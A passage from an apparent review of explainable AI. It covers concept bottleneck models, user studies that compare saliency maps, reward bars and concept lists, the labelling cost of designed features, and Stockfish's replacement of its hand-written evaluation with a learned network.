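With real photographs, researchers can rarely tell whether a failure comes from the model, the labels or a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial tasks to separate these causes. In one, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" according to a rule the researchers chose about the robots' body parts.

When the concepts were exactly those in the rule, the bottleneck worked as its supporters hope. Perfect corrections raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network.

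The team then gave the model a list of concepts that people might write after seeing only some of the robots, with six specific foot shapes instead of the general distinction between flat and pointed feet. Accuracy after perfect corrections was now only 85.7%, below the ordinary network's. About 40% of the test robots had foot shapes that were not on the list, so every foot concept was false for them, and corrections could not show whether their feet were pointed. Three kinds of bottleneck that are more flexible, because they can pass extra information to the verdict network, also did not beat the ordinary network. One of them did encode the missing foot shape internally, but in a form that its verdict network had not learned to use.

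A vision-language model then labelled the concepts in place of people. The standard bottleneck was right 71.9% of the time before any corrections and 53.6% after the team replaced all its uncertain concepts with the true values. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues instead rounded the bottleneck's own concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers about the robots, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The bottleneck's predictions had depended on the exact values of the scores, as in the example of 0.70 and 0.71. Developers could run the same check on any bottleneck without knowing the true values of the concepts.

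The benefit of interventions also depends on which mistakes the corrector makes. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring and the language model only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

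In another test, the team prevented the verdict network from counting knees as evidence against one type of robot. A practitioner might well impose this limit, since robots of both types have knees and the model detected them poorly. The model then stopped using knees at all, which made it more accurate before corrections. But correcting all its concepts now raised accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight, so selecting a model by its accuracy before corrections would favor the version that people could improve least.

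Concepts helped much more when they fully determined the answer. In another task, models had to decide whether a completed Sudoku was valid, and they could pass difficult boards to a person. The bottleneck had 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain every digit. Skirzyński and colleagues required 99% accuracy on the boards a model decided itself. Under this condition, the bottleneck could decide 80% of the boards and the ordinary network less than 3%, probably because the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule at once from limited examples.

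That advantage depends on detecting the concepts very reliably. If each of the 27 checks has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 24% of boards will have at least one wrong concept. If the chance is 3%, 56% will. When the team made the pictures blurrier, each check became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards the bottleneck could decide by itself fell from 80% to 59%.

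## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Skirzyński and colleagues used a simulated expert and a language model to correct their concepts, so their results don't show how people would handle that task. Researchers test whether meaningful features give people better explanations by asking participants to describe how a system works, predict what it will do, or tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

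### Reward bars and maps in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, recruiting 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. Two members of the team, Zoe Juozapaitis and Alan Fern, had helped develop reward decomposition. In the study's simple strategy game, an agent must attack an object in one of the four quarters of a map at every step, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damage to itself or its friends.

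The participants predicted what the agent would attack at each of 14 decisions, then saw what it chose. Some saw reward bars, which showed the agent's predicted gain or loss in each of six types of reward for each possible attack. Others saw saliency maps, both displays or neither.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against four basic ideas, worth 25% each. They added a little for subtler points, such as noticing that the agent took its future score into account, and deducted a little for errors.

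| Comparison of description scores | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both displays against neither | 8.369 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | 6.454 | 0.0123 |
| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who did not | 3.001 | 0.0858 |

Here F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the effect of the bars is significant. The F values imply that both effects are small, with bars accounting for about 5% of the variation in scores and maps for about 2.4%. These results don't establish that bars work better than maps, because Anderson and colleagues report no test of bars alone against maps alone. Only the group with both displays did significantly better than the group with neither.

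The scoring may also have favoured the bars. One of the four basic ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen bars. A chart of expected points makes this idea easy to notice, but it explains little about how this particular agent plays.

The bars did expose a flaw that nobody could have seen by watching the agent play. The agent never attacked a friend if it had any other option, yet it predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit friends by accident, and its predictions still allowed for those accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants noticed that the predicted penalties were too high, all of them among the roughly 60 who saw the bars, but developers would want to know about such an error.

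Maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, ten had seen maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so we would expect seven or eight of the 15 to have seen them even if maps made no difference.

Neither display consistently helped people predict the agent's next attack. At one point it attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of three similar ones, and everyone who had seen only bars predicted wrongly. The maps could have shown them how much weight the agent gave to its own health. At three other points, the group with both displays made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for everyone else combined.

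The experiment is a poor test of designed features because the maps used them too. The researchers made the maps by changing named properties of objects, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%, and seeing how the agent's predictions changed. Participants got a separate map for each property, so they could see which property mattered as well as where. The result might have favoured the bars more strongly if the maps had marked only pixels, but Anderson and colleagues did not test this.

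### When a map is enough

Other researchers have compared showing people saliency maps with giving them no explanation. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested maps made by hiding whole objects in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The 40 participants watched short clips of an agent playing and predicted its next move. Half of them also saw three screenshots of the moments before the move, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same moments. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%. The difference was not significant.

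The average hides some large differences between situations. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, as a person might, but 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would keep going down. In another situation, the screenshot group did better. The map group saw maps instead of screenshots, and the maps left out the walls of the maze, so the group may have learned more about the agent while missing information about the game.

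Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in a new photograph. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs and the network's answers for them. Those who also saw saliency maps for these examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Guessing would give about 50%, so the network remained largely unpredictable to both groups.

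Maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed what they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the map group's items were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or an outline. Without maps, the figure was 54.6%, and people mentioned colour and background more often. But a map cannot mark the contrast or brightness of a whole photograph, so if either of these affected the network, the maps could have drawn attention away from it.

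*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence on when maps help. It tested six kinds of map on three image classifiers, with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant studied three sets of five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each picture. After each set, the participant predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without maps, so a map could help only by teaching something general about the classifier. One group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the pictures without using the classifier. These maps did not help, so a useful map must do more than make people look more closely.

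One classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on whether the background was snow or grass. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers in the last test, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. Three kinds of map helped significantly, although the gains were smaller. The last classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the maps helped people predict its answers.

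Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed for the foxes because they show where a classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. A map that marks the background almost fully explains the husky classifier, but a map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether their width, colour or pointedness matters. Colin and colleagues also found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports their suggestion. This pattern fits the goldfinch's wing example, but it rests on only three classifiers, and they did not test whether a named feature such as "wide ears" would have helped with the foxes.

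They also found that the maps with the best faithfulness scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. In Kares and colleagues' comparison, too, the maps that scored best did not help people most. The participants, who were graduates in information or communication technology, studied three pictures and their maps for each of 12 kinds of object, then estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind correctly. Their estimates were wrong by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, about 20 with Guided Backpropagation and about 21 with LIME. The study had no group without maps, so it is unclear whether even Grad-CAM improved the estimates.

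### How many concepts people can use

A list of named concepts might help if the problem with the foxes is that maps don't show *what* matters. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found two difficulties with such lists.

A concept can be harder to recognise than the thing it is supposed to explain. An explanation that a photograph shows a bathroom because it contains a shower suggests that the network detects the shower and uses it to identify the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether this was plausible by training simple classifiers to detect each concept from the internal numbers of an ordinary image network. On a scale where 100% is perfect, bathrooms scored 43.3%, but showers scored 18.8% and bathtubs 11.1%. Across the bird photographs in CUB, the median score was 65.9% for species and 2.3% for concepts.

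If a network can recognise a bathroom more reliably than anything in it, the explanation may have the reasoning backwards, as it may for the bird models. The low scores don't prove this, because a network can combine many unreliable signs into a reliable classification. Mistakes in the concept labels, which are common in CUB, may also lower the scores.

People also struggle with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to work out which of four types of scene a model had chosen for a photograph. Most participants saw a list of concepts and ticked the ones they could find in the photograph. The computer then added up the points those concepts gave to each type of scene. The other participants saw ten example pictures for each type instead.

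| Explanation | Concepts noticed, of those present | Median time per photograph | Model's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People missed more than a quarter of the concepts in a photograph even when they had only eight to look for. This is a problem for anyone who has to correct a concept bottleneck model. At the pace of the 32-concept group, a person would need more than two and a half minutes per photograph to check all 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird model, and would probably miss many of them.

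The concept lists also gave people little advantage over example pictures in predicting the model's choice, and took longer to use. The comparison favored the concepts, because Ramaswamy and colleagues included only photographs for which ticking every concept correctly would lead to the model's actual choice. Participants in the concept groups therefore made errors mainly because they misjudged what was in the picture. If a system displayed its own concept scores, people wouldn't have to make these judgments, but they would have to trust the scores.

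In a separate question, participants saw how many of the model's predictions each length of list could explain and chose the length they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. They base this limit on participants' preferences among five options, since they did not test how well people cope with longer lists. Predictions did not get noticeably worse between 8 and 32 concepts. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

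### Contrast without designed features

Lin and colleagues' explanations are attractive both because they name features and because they compare the chosen action with an alternative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) makes such comparisons without naming features. Its method forces a simulated car to take its second-choice action, lets it drive on as usual for a few steps, and shows the result in a video beside what the car actually did.

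Three agents learned to drive on a motorway, with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of these each agent gave more weight to. In one experiment, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation, and in another, 49 people saw three kinds in turn.

| Explanation | Preferences identified, 115 people | Preferences identified, 49 people |
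|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent driving | 31% | – |
| Videos of the alternative action | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between bars and videos. The videos did surprisingly well, given that the questions were about types of reward and the bars name those types. This result also counts against the premise that an explanation without meaningful features must be a picture laid over the raw input. A video of what would have happened is still visual, but it shows consequences, which a saliency map cannot.

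People who saw both videos and bars did significantly better than people who saw only one of them. Amitai and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary, but some of the improvement may have come from being able to compare two sets of bars. The group with both displays saw bars for the chosen action and the alternative, while the group with only bars saw them just for the chosen action. Testing a group that saw both sets of bars but no video would have shown whether it did.

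Contrastive explanations are not always helpful. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) gave people decision trees with written rules for how an agent behaved in a maze. The complete rules described what the agent did in every situation. The contrastive rules described only where it differed from a character called Alice, whose simple strategy the participants had memorised. Participants predicted the agent's next move using each kind of rule.

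The 51 people who passed the practice questions were faster with complete rules when both sets were long or when the complete set was shorter. Contrastive rules did not save time even when they were much shorter. Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's strategy in mind took extra effort.

Users of the lander wouldn't need to make that effort, because the alternative is a single action they have just asked about. Both sets of maze rules used the same named features, such as the agent's position and whether a wall blocked its way, so the study tests only the form of an explanation. Still, it undermines the assumption that people understand an explanation better just because it is contrastive.

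### Preference and trust

People are poor judges of which explanations help them. In the motorway study, 57% of the people who saw all three kinds of explanation ranked the videos first, and 53% ranked the combination last, although it had helped them most. One participant called the combination "too confusing". Among those who saw only one kind, the people given just clips of the agent driving were the most satisfied on average, at 5.4 out of 7, though the differences were not significant. Kares and colleagues also found no significant differences in satisfaction or trust between the three kinds of map.

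Some of the support for named features comes from such preferences. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps and examples because the concept-based ones resembled human reasoning. Rossberg and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons of readable features also measured preference. These results matter to anyone who needs people to accept a system, but they don't show that people understand it.

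An appealing explanation can do harm if it makes a wrong answer more convincing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods for explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 participants. The methods included Grad-CAM and two models that match parts of a picture with prototypes, which are typical parts that the network has learned from its training images. The explanations led people to trust the classifiers even when the predictions were wrong, and were not distinct enough to help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

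*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the study was unfair to the prototype models. Kim and colleagues asked for detailed ratings of vague qualities, on which people's opinions can differ greatly. They also hid the numbers showing how strongly each prototype matched. The paper proposes a competing evaluation method, so its criticism is not disinterested, but hiding the strength of a match does remove information that the model uses. The criticism applies less to the Grad-CAM result, because Grad-CAM has no prototypes.

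None of the four methods gives reasons in named features, so the study doesn't show whether such reasons would be less misleading. They might be more misleading, because "yellow beak" sounds like a good reason for a classification even if the score behind it reflects something else, while a blurred patch over a bird's head doesn't specify a feature.

### What the comparisons isolate

To attribute a result to named features, a researcher would need to compare two explanations that differ only in whether they use such features. None of these experiments quite makes that comparison.

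| Study | Participants | What they had to do | Explanations compared | Obstacle to crediting named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Describe and predict a game agent | Reward bars, maps, both, neither | The maps also used named properties |
| Iyer and colleagues | 40 | Predict a game agent | Object maps, screenshots | The maps replaced the view of the game |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 64 | Predict a classifier | Maps, no maps | No group saw named features |
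| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 | Predict three classifiers | Six kinds of map, no maps | No group saw named features |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 125 | Predict a classifier | Concept lists, example pictures | Only the concept groups had to search the picture |
| Amitai and colleagues | 115 and 49 | Identify agents' preferences | Reward bars, videos, both | Bars and videos also differ in display and contrast |
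| Narayanan and colleagues | 51 | Predict a maze agent | Complete rules, contrastive rules | Both kinds used the same features |

The studies by Ramaswamy and Amitai come closest, since all participants judged the same models and some saw no named features. In both, named features had a small advantage that could easily be due to chance. Amitai and colleagues also mention earlier studies that added explanations to clips of an agent's behaviour. In those, reward bars improved people's performance and maps helped less, but the bars and maps again differed in more than their features.

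A fairer test could use one lander agent and explain the same choice to everyone, such as why it fired the main engine instead of the left one. One group would see the contributions of tilt, velocity and the other named features. Another would see a map contrasting the same two actions, like those VisionMask produces. Participants would then predict the agent's choices in new situations, without an explanation in front of them. These should include some situations that the agent handles badly, because participants in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues expected the network to be right about 67% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs.

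## What designed features cost in labour and performance

Even if a fairer test showed that named features help people, that benefit would have to outweigh the labour they require and any loss of performance. Lin and colleagues claim that developers can often get such features with reasonable effort, and the lander's eight features took almost none. In other settings, someone has to choose the features, label examples of them, check that the labels and the network's estimates are right, and maintain all of this when the data or the task changes. This labour is the *acquisition cost*. Restricting a network to the features may also make its decisions less accurate for as long as the system is in use.

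### Four kinds of labour

The bird photographs in CUB show how quickly labelling adds up. There are 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, so a full set of labels takes

11,788 × 312 = 3,677,856 judgments

Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study took about 46 seconds to look for 32 concepts in a photograph. At that pace, one person would need nearly 1,500 hours to label the bird photographs. The participants also missed over 40% of the concepts that were present.

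A table of 112 concepts for 200 species has only 22,400 cells. The same person could fill it in about nine hours, perhaps from a field guide without looking at the photographs. But such a table gives every bird of a species the same labels, which is how the bird models learned to predict body features from the head. Koh and colleagues' table saved no work, because they computed it from the crowdworkers' millions of judgments.

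Choosing features badly wastes labels. As Saralajew and colleagues explain, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote and then dropped the attributes that too few species had, which left 112 of the 312. About 2.4 million judgments, or 64% of the total, concerned attributes the models never used. Choosing the features first would avoid this waste, but only if somebody already knows which ones will matter. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot task, the feature list looked reasonable but described feet in the wrong way, which made the bottleneck less accurate than an ordinary network, even after perfect corrections.

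Checking whether a model has learned its concepts is difficult because average accuracy can hide how well it detects the ones that matter most. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a bottleneck that grades pain in sheep from eight facial signs. Its concept accuracy averaged 80.1% across the signs. The paper argues that this average, which studies usually report as evidence that a model has learned its concepts, misdescribes the model because the model gave up some accuracy on two very common states to detect the rare ones that vets care about. A model that favoured the common states over the rare ones could score higher. For example, if a sign appears in 5% of faces, a model that never reports it is right about that sign 95% of the time.

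The paper recommends measuring how often the model detects each concept when it is present, which takes more labels. About 100 examples of a sign would be enough to estimate its detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points, but if the sign appears in 5% of faces, someone has to examine about 2,000 faces to find that many examples.

Studies of concept bottleneck models rarely measure maintenance, because researchers usually train a model once and report the results. A hospital that uses a model for years has to repeat some of the work of building it. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, for example, someone must check that the "narrow joint space" score still means the same thing, and may have to label new images.

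### Labelling fewer examples

An agent that learns a game from its screen needs even more labels than a bird classifier, because it may process millions of screens in training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train such an agent with a concept bottleneck while labelling only a few hundred or a few thousand screens. One network, g, estimates the concepts from the screen, and another, f, chooses an action from those estimates.

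LICORICE divides the labelling budget over several rounds, because an untrained agent sees only the early part of a game and labels collected then would miss the rest. For example, an agent that has not learned to pick up a key will never reach the room behind the locked door. In each round, the agent plays with its current skills, someone labels some of the screens it reaches, and g learns from all the labels so far. The algorithm then freezes g and trains f by ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved agent reaches new situations, which supply the screens for the next round.

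Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would mostly repeat the same information. The algorithm keeps each screen as a candidate for labelling with a fixed probability, which spreads the candidates out over time. It also collects more candidates than the budget allows.

To choose among the candidates, LICORICE trains several separate concept networks on the existing labels and looks for screens on which they disagree. For a concept with a few possible values, the disagreement over a screen s is

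α(s) = 1 − (share of the networks that give the most common answer)

If three of five networks classify a door as open and two classify it as closed, α is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, α is 0, and a label would probably add little. For numerical concepts, the algorithm uses the variance of the networks' estimates instead.

Ye and colleagues tested this on five games and compared it with an earlier method that needs a label for every screen.

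| Game | Concepts per screen | Screens labelled by LICORICE | Screens labelled by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, from images | 4 | 500 | 4 million |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million |

Agents trained with either method earned nearly as much reward as an agent given the true concepts. LICORICE's concept estimates were also about as accurate as the other method's, except in Pong, where they were clearly worse. Removing any of LICORICE's three steps lowered the reward in at least one game. The Cart Pole agent earned only 53% of the maximum with a single round of labelling, the DynamicObstacles agent earned 58% without the disagreement rule, and the DoorKey agent earned 78% without spreading out the screens.

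These numbers understate the work a person would have to do. A label for one screen includes a value for every concept, so 5,000 Pong screens require 35,000 values. Many values are also much harder to supply than a yes or no, since the Boxing concepts are positions with 160 or 210 possible values and some Pong concepts can only be worked out from several frames. In the experiments, the researchers read the concepts from the games' code or memory, so nobody had to label screens by hand. They also found the budgets by increasing them until the agents did well. A developer who did the same would have to pay for the labels along the way.

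### Concepts and labels from other models

Replacing the human labellers with a model reduces the work further. In the bottlenecks that Tapli and colleagues examined, a language model proposes concepts, such as "webbed feet" for a duck, and a vision-language model scores how well each one fits an image. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two alternatives to these scores. An object detector can draw a box around any webbed feet it finds, or a vision-language model can answer the question "Are there webbed feet in this image?"

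Machine labelling still costs money at scale. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) estimates that running an object detector over all of ImageNet for every concept would take about 300 GPU-days, or 300 days on one graphics processor. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost $14,400. Human labelling would cost far more, since even 100 concepts for each of 1.2 million photographs would require 120 million judgments. The paper's own method reduces the work to about 1,000 images per concept, chosen by what already activates inside a trained network.

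Label accuracy is the bigger problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared bottlenecks trained on machine labels with those trained on expert labels. The machine labels were not yet an accurate substitute. They made the concept estimates worse and, on some datasets, increased leakage.

LICORICE shows that how well a model can supply the labels depends heavily on the task. When GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, labelled the concepts, agents earned 83% of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other three games. In a sample of screens, GPT-4o got 13% of the concepts wrong in DynamicObstacles, 30% in DoorKey, 82% in Boxing and 87% in Pong. Newer models would probably do better, but their accuracy would still need checking.

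The DoorKey result shows that high reward does not guarantee accurate concepts. The agent earned most of the available reward but got 31% of its concepts wrong, about the same as GPT-4o. Developers who checked only the reward might have been satisfied, even though nearly a third of the statements in the agent's explanations were false. *Clarity* (2026) found the same problem in bottlenecks for images, which can maintain high accuracy even when their concepts are substantially misaligned with what the names mean.

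Collecting more machine labels doesn't necessarily help either. In some games, Ye and colleagues found that the agent's reward and concept accuracy fluctuated as the labelling budget grew. Unrelated labelling mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But if a model marks webbed feet as present whenever a photograph shows water, more photographs of ponds will only reinforce that mistake in the bottleneck.

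### Choosing features after training

A developer can avoid labelling altogether by training the network first and then selecting features from what it has learned. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining an existing image or text network, left unchanged, with a sparse autoencoder, which supplies a large pool of candidate units, not yet named.

They also train an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", on the same image or text network. AnyBottle then builds a bottleneck that imitates the teacher, adding one unit at a time:

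1. It finds the inputs where the bottleneck's answers differ most from the teacher's.
2. Within those inputs, it finds the regions that the teacher relies on and the bottleneck does not.
3. It lists the unused units that respond strongly in those regions.
4. It adds the unit that best accounts for the remaining difference, and retrains the bottleneck.

The score in the last step is

score = ‖cᵀR‖ ÷ ‖c‖

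where c lists how active the unit is on each input, and R is the part of the teacher's answers that the units chosen so far cannot reproduce. A unit scores highly if it is active on the inputs where the bottleneck still falls short. Dividing by ‖c‖ prevents a unit from winning just because its activations are large. On a set of everyday photographs, round 11 added a unit for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

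A final round of training trains the bottleneck to predict from only the first few units on the list, so that it can stop early on easy cases. It needed two units to recognise one gorilla with 90% confidence and 14 to recognise a polar bear with 95% confidence.

AnyBottle matched or beat the teacher on four of the six image datasets and came within two percentage points on the others. On average, it used 145 units and was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. On a set of news articles, it was 90.4% accurate with about 94 units, and a simple classifier using all 31,477 active units scored about the same.

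However, good accuracy doesn't show that the chosen units mean anything. When Stammer and colleagues picked units from the pool at random, the bottleneck needed more of them (231 on average), but its accuracy was still only 2.1 points below the teacher's. In Tapli and colleagues' experiments, random strings of letters also did surprisingly well as concepts.

In the last step, an automated system proposes a name for each unit and tests it by generating or editing images, for example by changing an object's colour to see whether the unit responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the results, and they have not verified the names themselves. They describe this as checking a few dozen names instead of thousands, but with an average of 145 units, there would often be more. Checking a list of names instead of labelling thousands of images saves a lot of labour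 if the names are right.

A person also needs to check whether a well-named unit is a good reason for a prediction. AnyBottle copies the teacher, so if the teacher recognises goldfinches by thistles, the bottleneck will too. Its accuracy also depends on the quality of the teacher. With a teacher barely better than chance at classifying sentences from medical abstracts, AnyBottle was right 43.8% of the time, while a simple classifier using the full pool was right 70.9% of the time.

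### The bitter lesson and Rudin's reply

Cheaper labels would not help much if designed features always made systems perform worse. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that they do in the long run. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and general methods that could use more computing power eventually performed better. SIFT and HOG fit this pattern well.

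Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed that there is a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, complicated models are often no more accurate than simple ones. Building a model that people can understand may even improve accuracy, because its builders can notice and fix errors in the data.

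Sutton and Rudin could both be right about their own examples. Sutton was describing decades of research on problems such as speech recognition, where the input is raw, whereas Rudin was mainly describing a choice developers face today with records such as criminal histories. Chess is a useful test because it lies between these cases. Its input is perfectly structured, and experts have had centuries to work out which features matter, but it was also one of Sutton's examples.

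### What happened in chess

Stockfish is a free chess engine that people have improved for years by testing each change over thousands of games. It searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Until 2020, a hand-written formula did the evaluating. The University of Vermont reproduces the part for the middle of the game, which adds up White's advantage in each of a list of named terms:

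value = (White's pieces − Black's pieces) + (White's mobility − Black's mobility) + (White's threats − Black's threats) + …

Other terms cover pawns, passed pawns, space and king safety. A copy of the engine's code on Hugging Face contains a routine that lists the score for each of these terms. A player could learn, for example, that White was ahead on space but behind on threats. The list explained a position's value unusually clearly, but it only partly explained the choice of move, which also depended on the search.

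In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that computes the value from basic inputs. They had trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, with each evaluation calculated by searching ahead. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the version with the network played 60,000 fast games against the version with the formula, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing the rest. That is a score of 63%, or a lead of 92.8 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players. When both versions had twice as much time and eight processor threads instead of one, the lead was 89.5 points over 40,000 games, so extra searching did little to reduce the network's advantage.

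Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. That estimate includes the effect of other improvements in the release. The engine kept the formula alongside the network for a while, but used it less and less. By August 2023, it used the formula only for positions that one side had almost won, where the formula's speed mattered more than its accuracy.

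The Stockfish developers then deleted the classical evaluation formula. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that the formula made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code but added only about 2 Elo points. In a test of 100,000 games, the engine without it lost 25,592 and won 24,916. This is a rare measurement of the work of maintaining designed features, and the developers decided that the benefit no longer justified that work. In Stockfish 16.1, a second, smaller network took over the easily decided positions.

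By then the gap had grown. The project's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, put the formula about 250 points behind the network. A player with a 250-point lead should score about 81%. The increase from about 90 points fits Sutton's description, since the learned evaluation kept improving with more data and better training. But the comparison also became less fair, because developers had little reason to keep improving a formula they were about to replace.

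People still design features to improve the engine's performance. Stockfish 18 gives its network new inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and "threats" was also a term in the old formula. The release is up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, though it also improved the search and the training. The new inputs do not bring back the itemised explanation, because the network combines them with its other inputs in ways that nobody has named.

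Chess is therefore a clear case of explainability reducing performance, even with perfectly structured data. But it does not show that named features alone were responsible. The old evaluation combined its terms by a mostly fixed formula, whereas Lin and colleagues' agent learns how to combine its features and lost no performance in their games. None of these tests included a network given only the formula's named terms, which would have shown how much of the 250-point gap came from the terms and how much from how the formula combined them.

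Rudin's examples may also differ from chess in how predictable the outcome is. A chess position contains everything needed to work out the best move, so there is always more information for a more complex evaluation to use. Whether someone will commit another crime, by contrast, depends on events that no record contains, so once a simple model has captured the few patterns in the data, there may be none left for a more complex model to use.

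The value of extra performance also depends on the user. In the discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user called the removal a very bad idea because the formula, though weaker than the network, was better suited to people. The older engine was already far stronger than any human, so someone learning chess could lose 250 points of engine strength without noticing, but would notice the loss of the itemised scores. A team preparing an engine for a tournament would value the extra strength more than the scores.

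### Do bottlenecks still lose accuracy?

Tapli and colleagues (2026) report that networks with bottlenecks are often less accurate than networks without them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, agree that accuracy usually falls but claim to have avoided the loss. They trained three kinds of image network on four datasets, with and without a final layer whose units can only be on or off. In the 12 comparisons, the effect of adding this layer ranged from a loss of 0.3 points of accuracy to a gain of 1.4.

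| Study | Task | When the concepts got their names | Bottleneck | Without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapli and colleagues | 100 categories of photograph | Before training | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* | Pain in sheep, three grades | Before training | κ = 0.524 | κ = 0.609 |
| Park and colleagues | 200 species of bird | After training | 88.5% | 87.1% |
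| Stammer and colleagues | News articles by topic | After training | 90.4% | 90.5% |

In the sheep row, κ measures agreement with the correct grades, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The difference of 0.085 is about as large as the variation between test runs, so the true loss in performance could be smaller or larger.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as a concept. The bottlenecks that lost accuracy had to use concepts named in advance. The others could learn whatever units worked best and have them named afterwards, so it is not surprising that they lost little. The comparison for AnyBottle is also weaker, because its teacher is a small classifier on top of an unchanged network. Training the whole network for the task might have produced a more accurate baseline.

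This freedom can produce names that are hard to check, as it did for Park and colleagues. To name a unit, they gave a language model two lists of bird species, those that switched the unit on and those that did not, and asked what distinguished them. They gave it no photographs. For one unit, it proposed the difference between birds that forage on land in woods and birds that live on water or in the air. That may be true of the two lists, but a birdwatcher cannot tell from a photograph of a perched bird whether the network got its foraging habits right. Park and colleagues found the name consistent with sample photographs, but this is weak evidence because many other differences between the birds would fit the same photographs.

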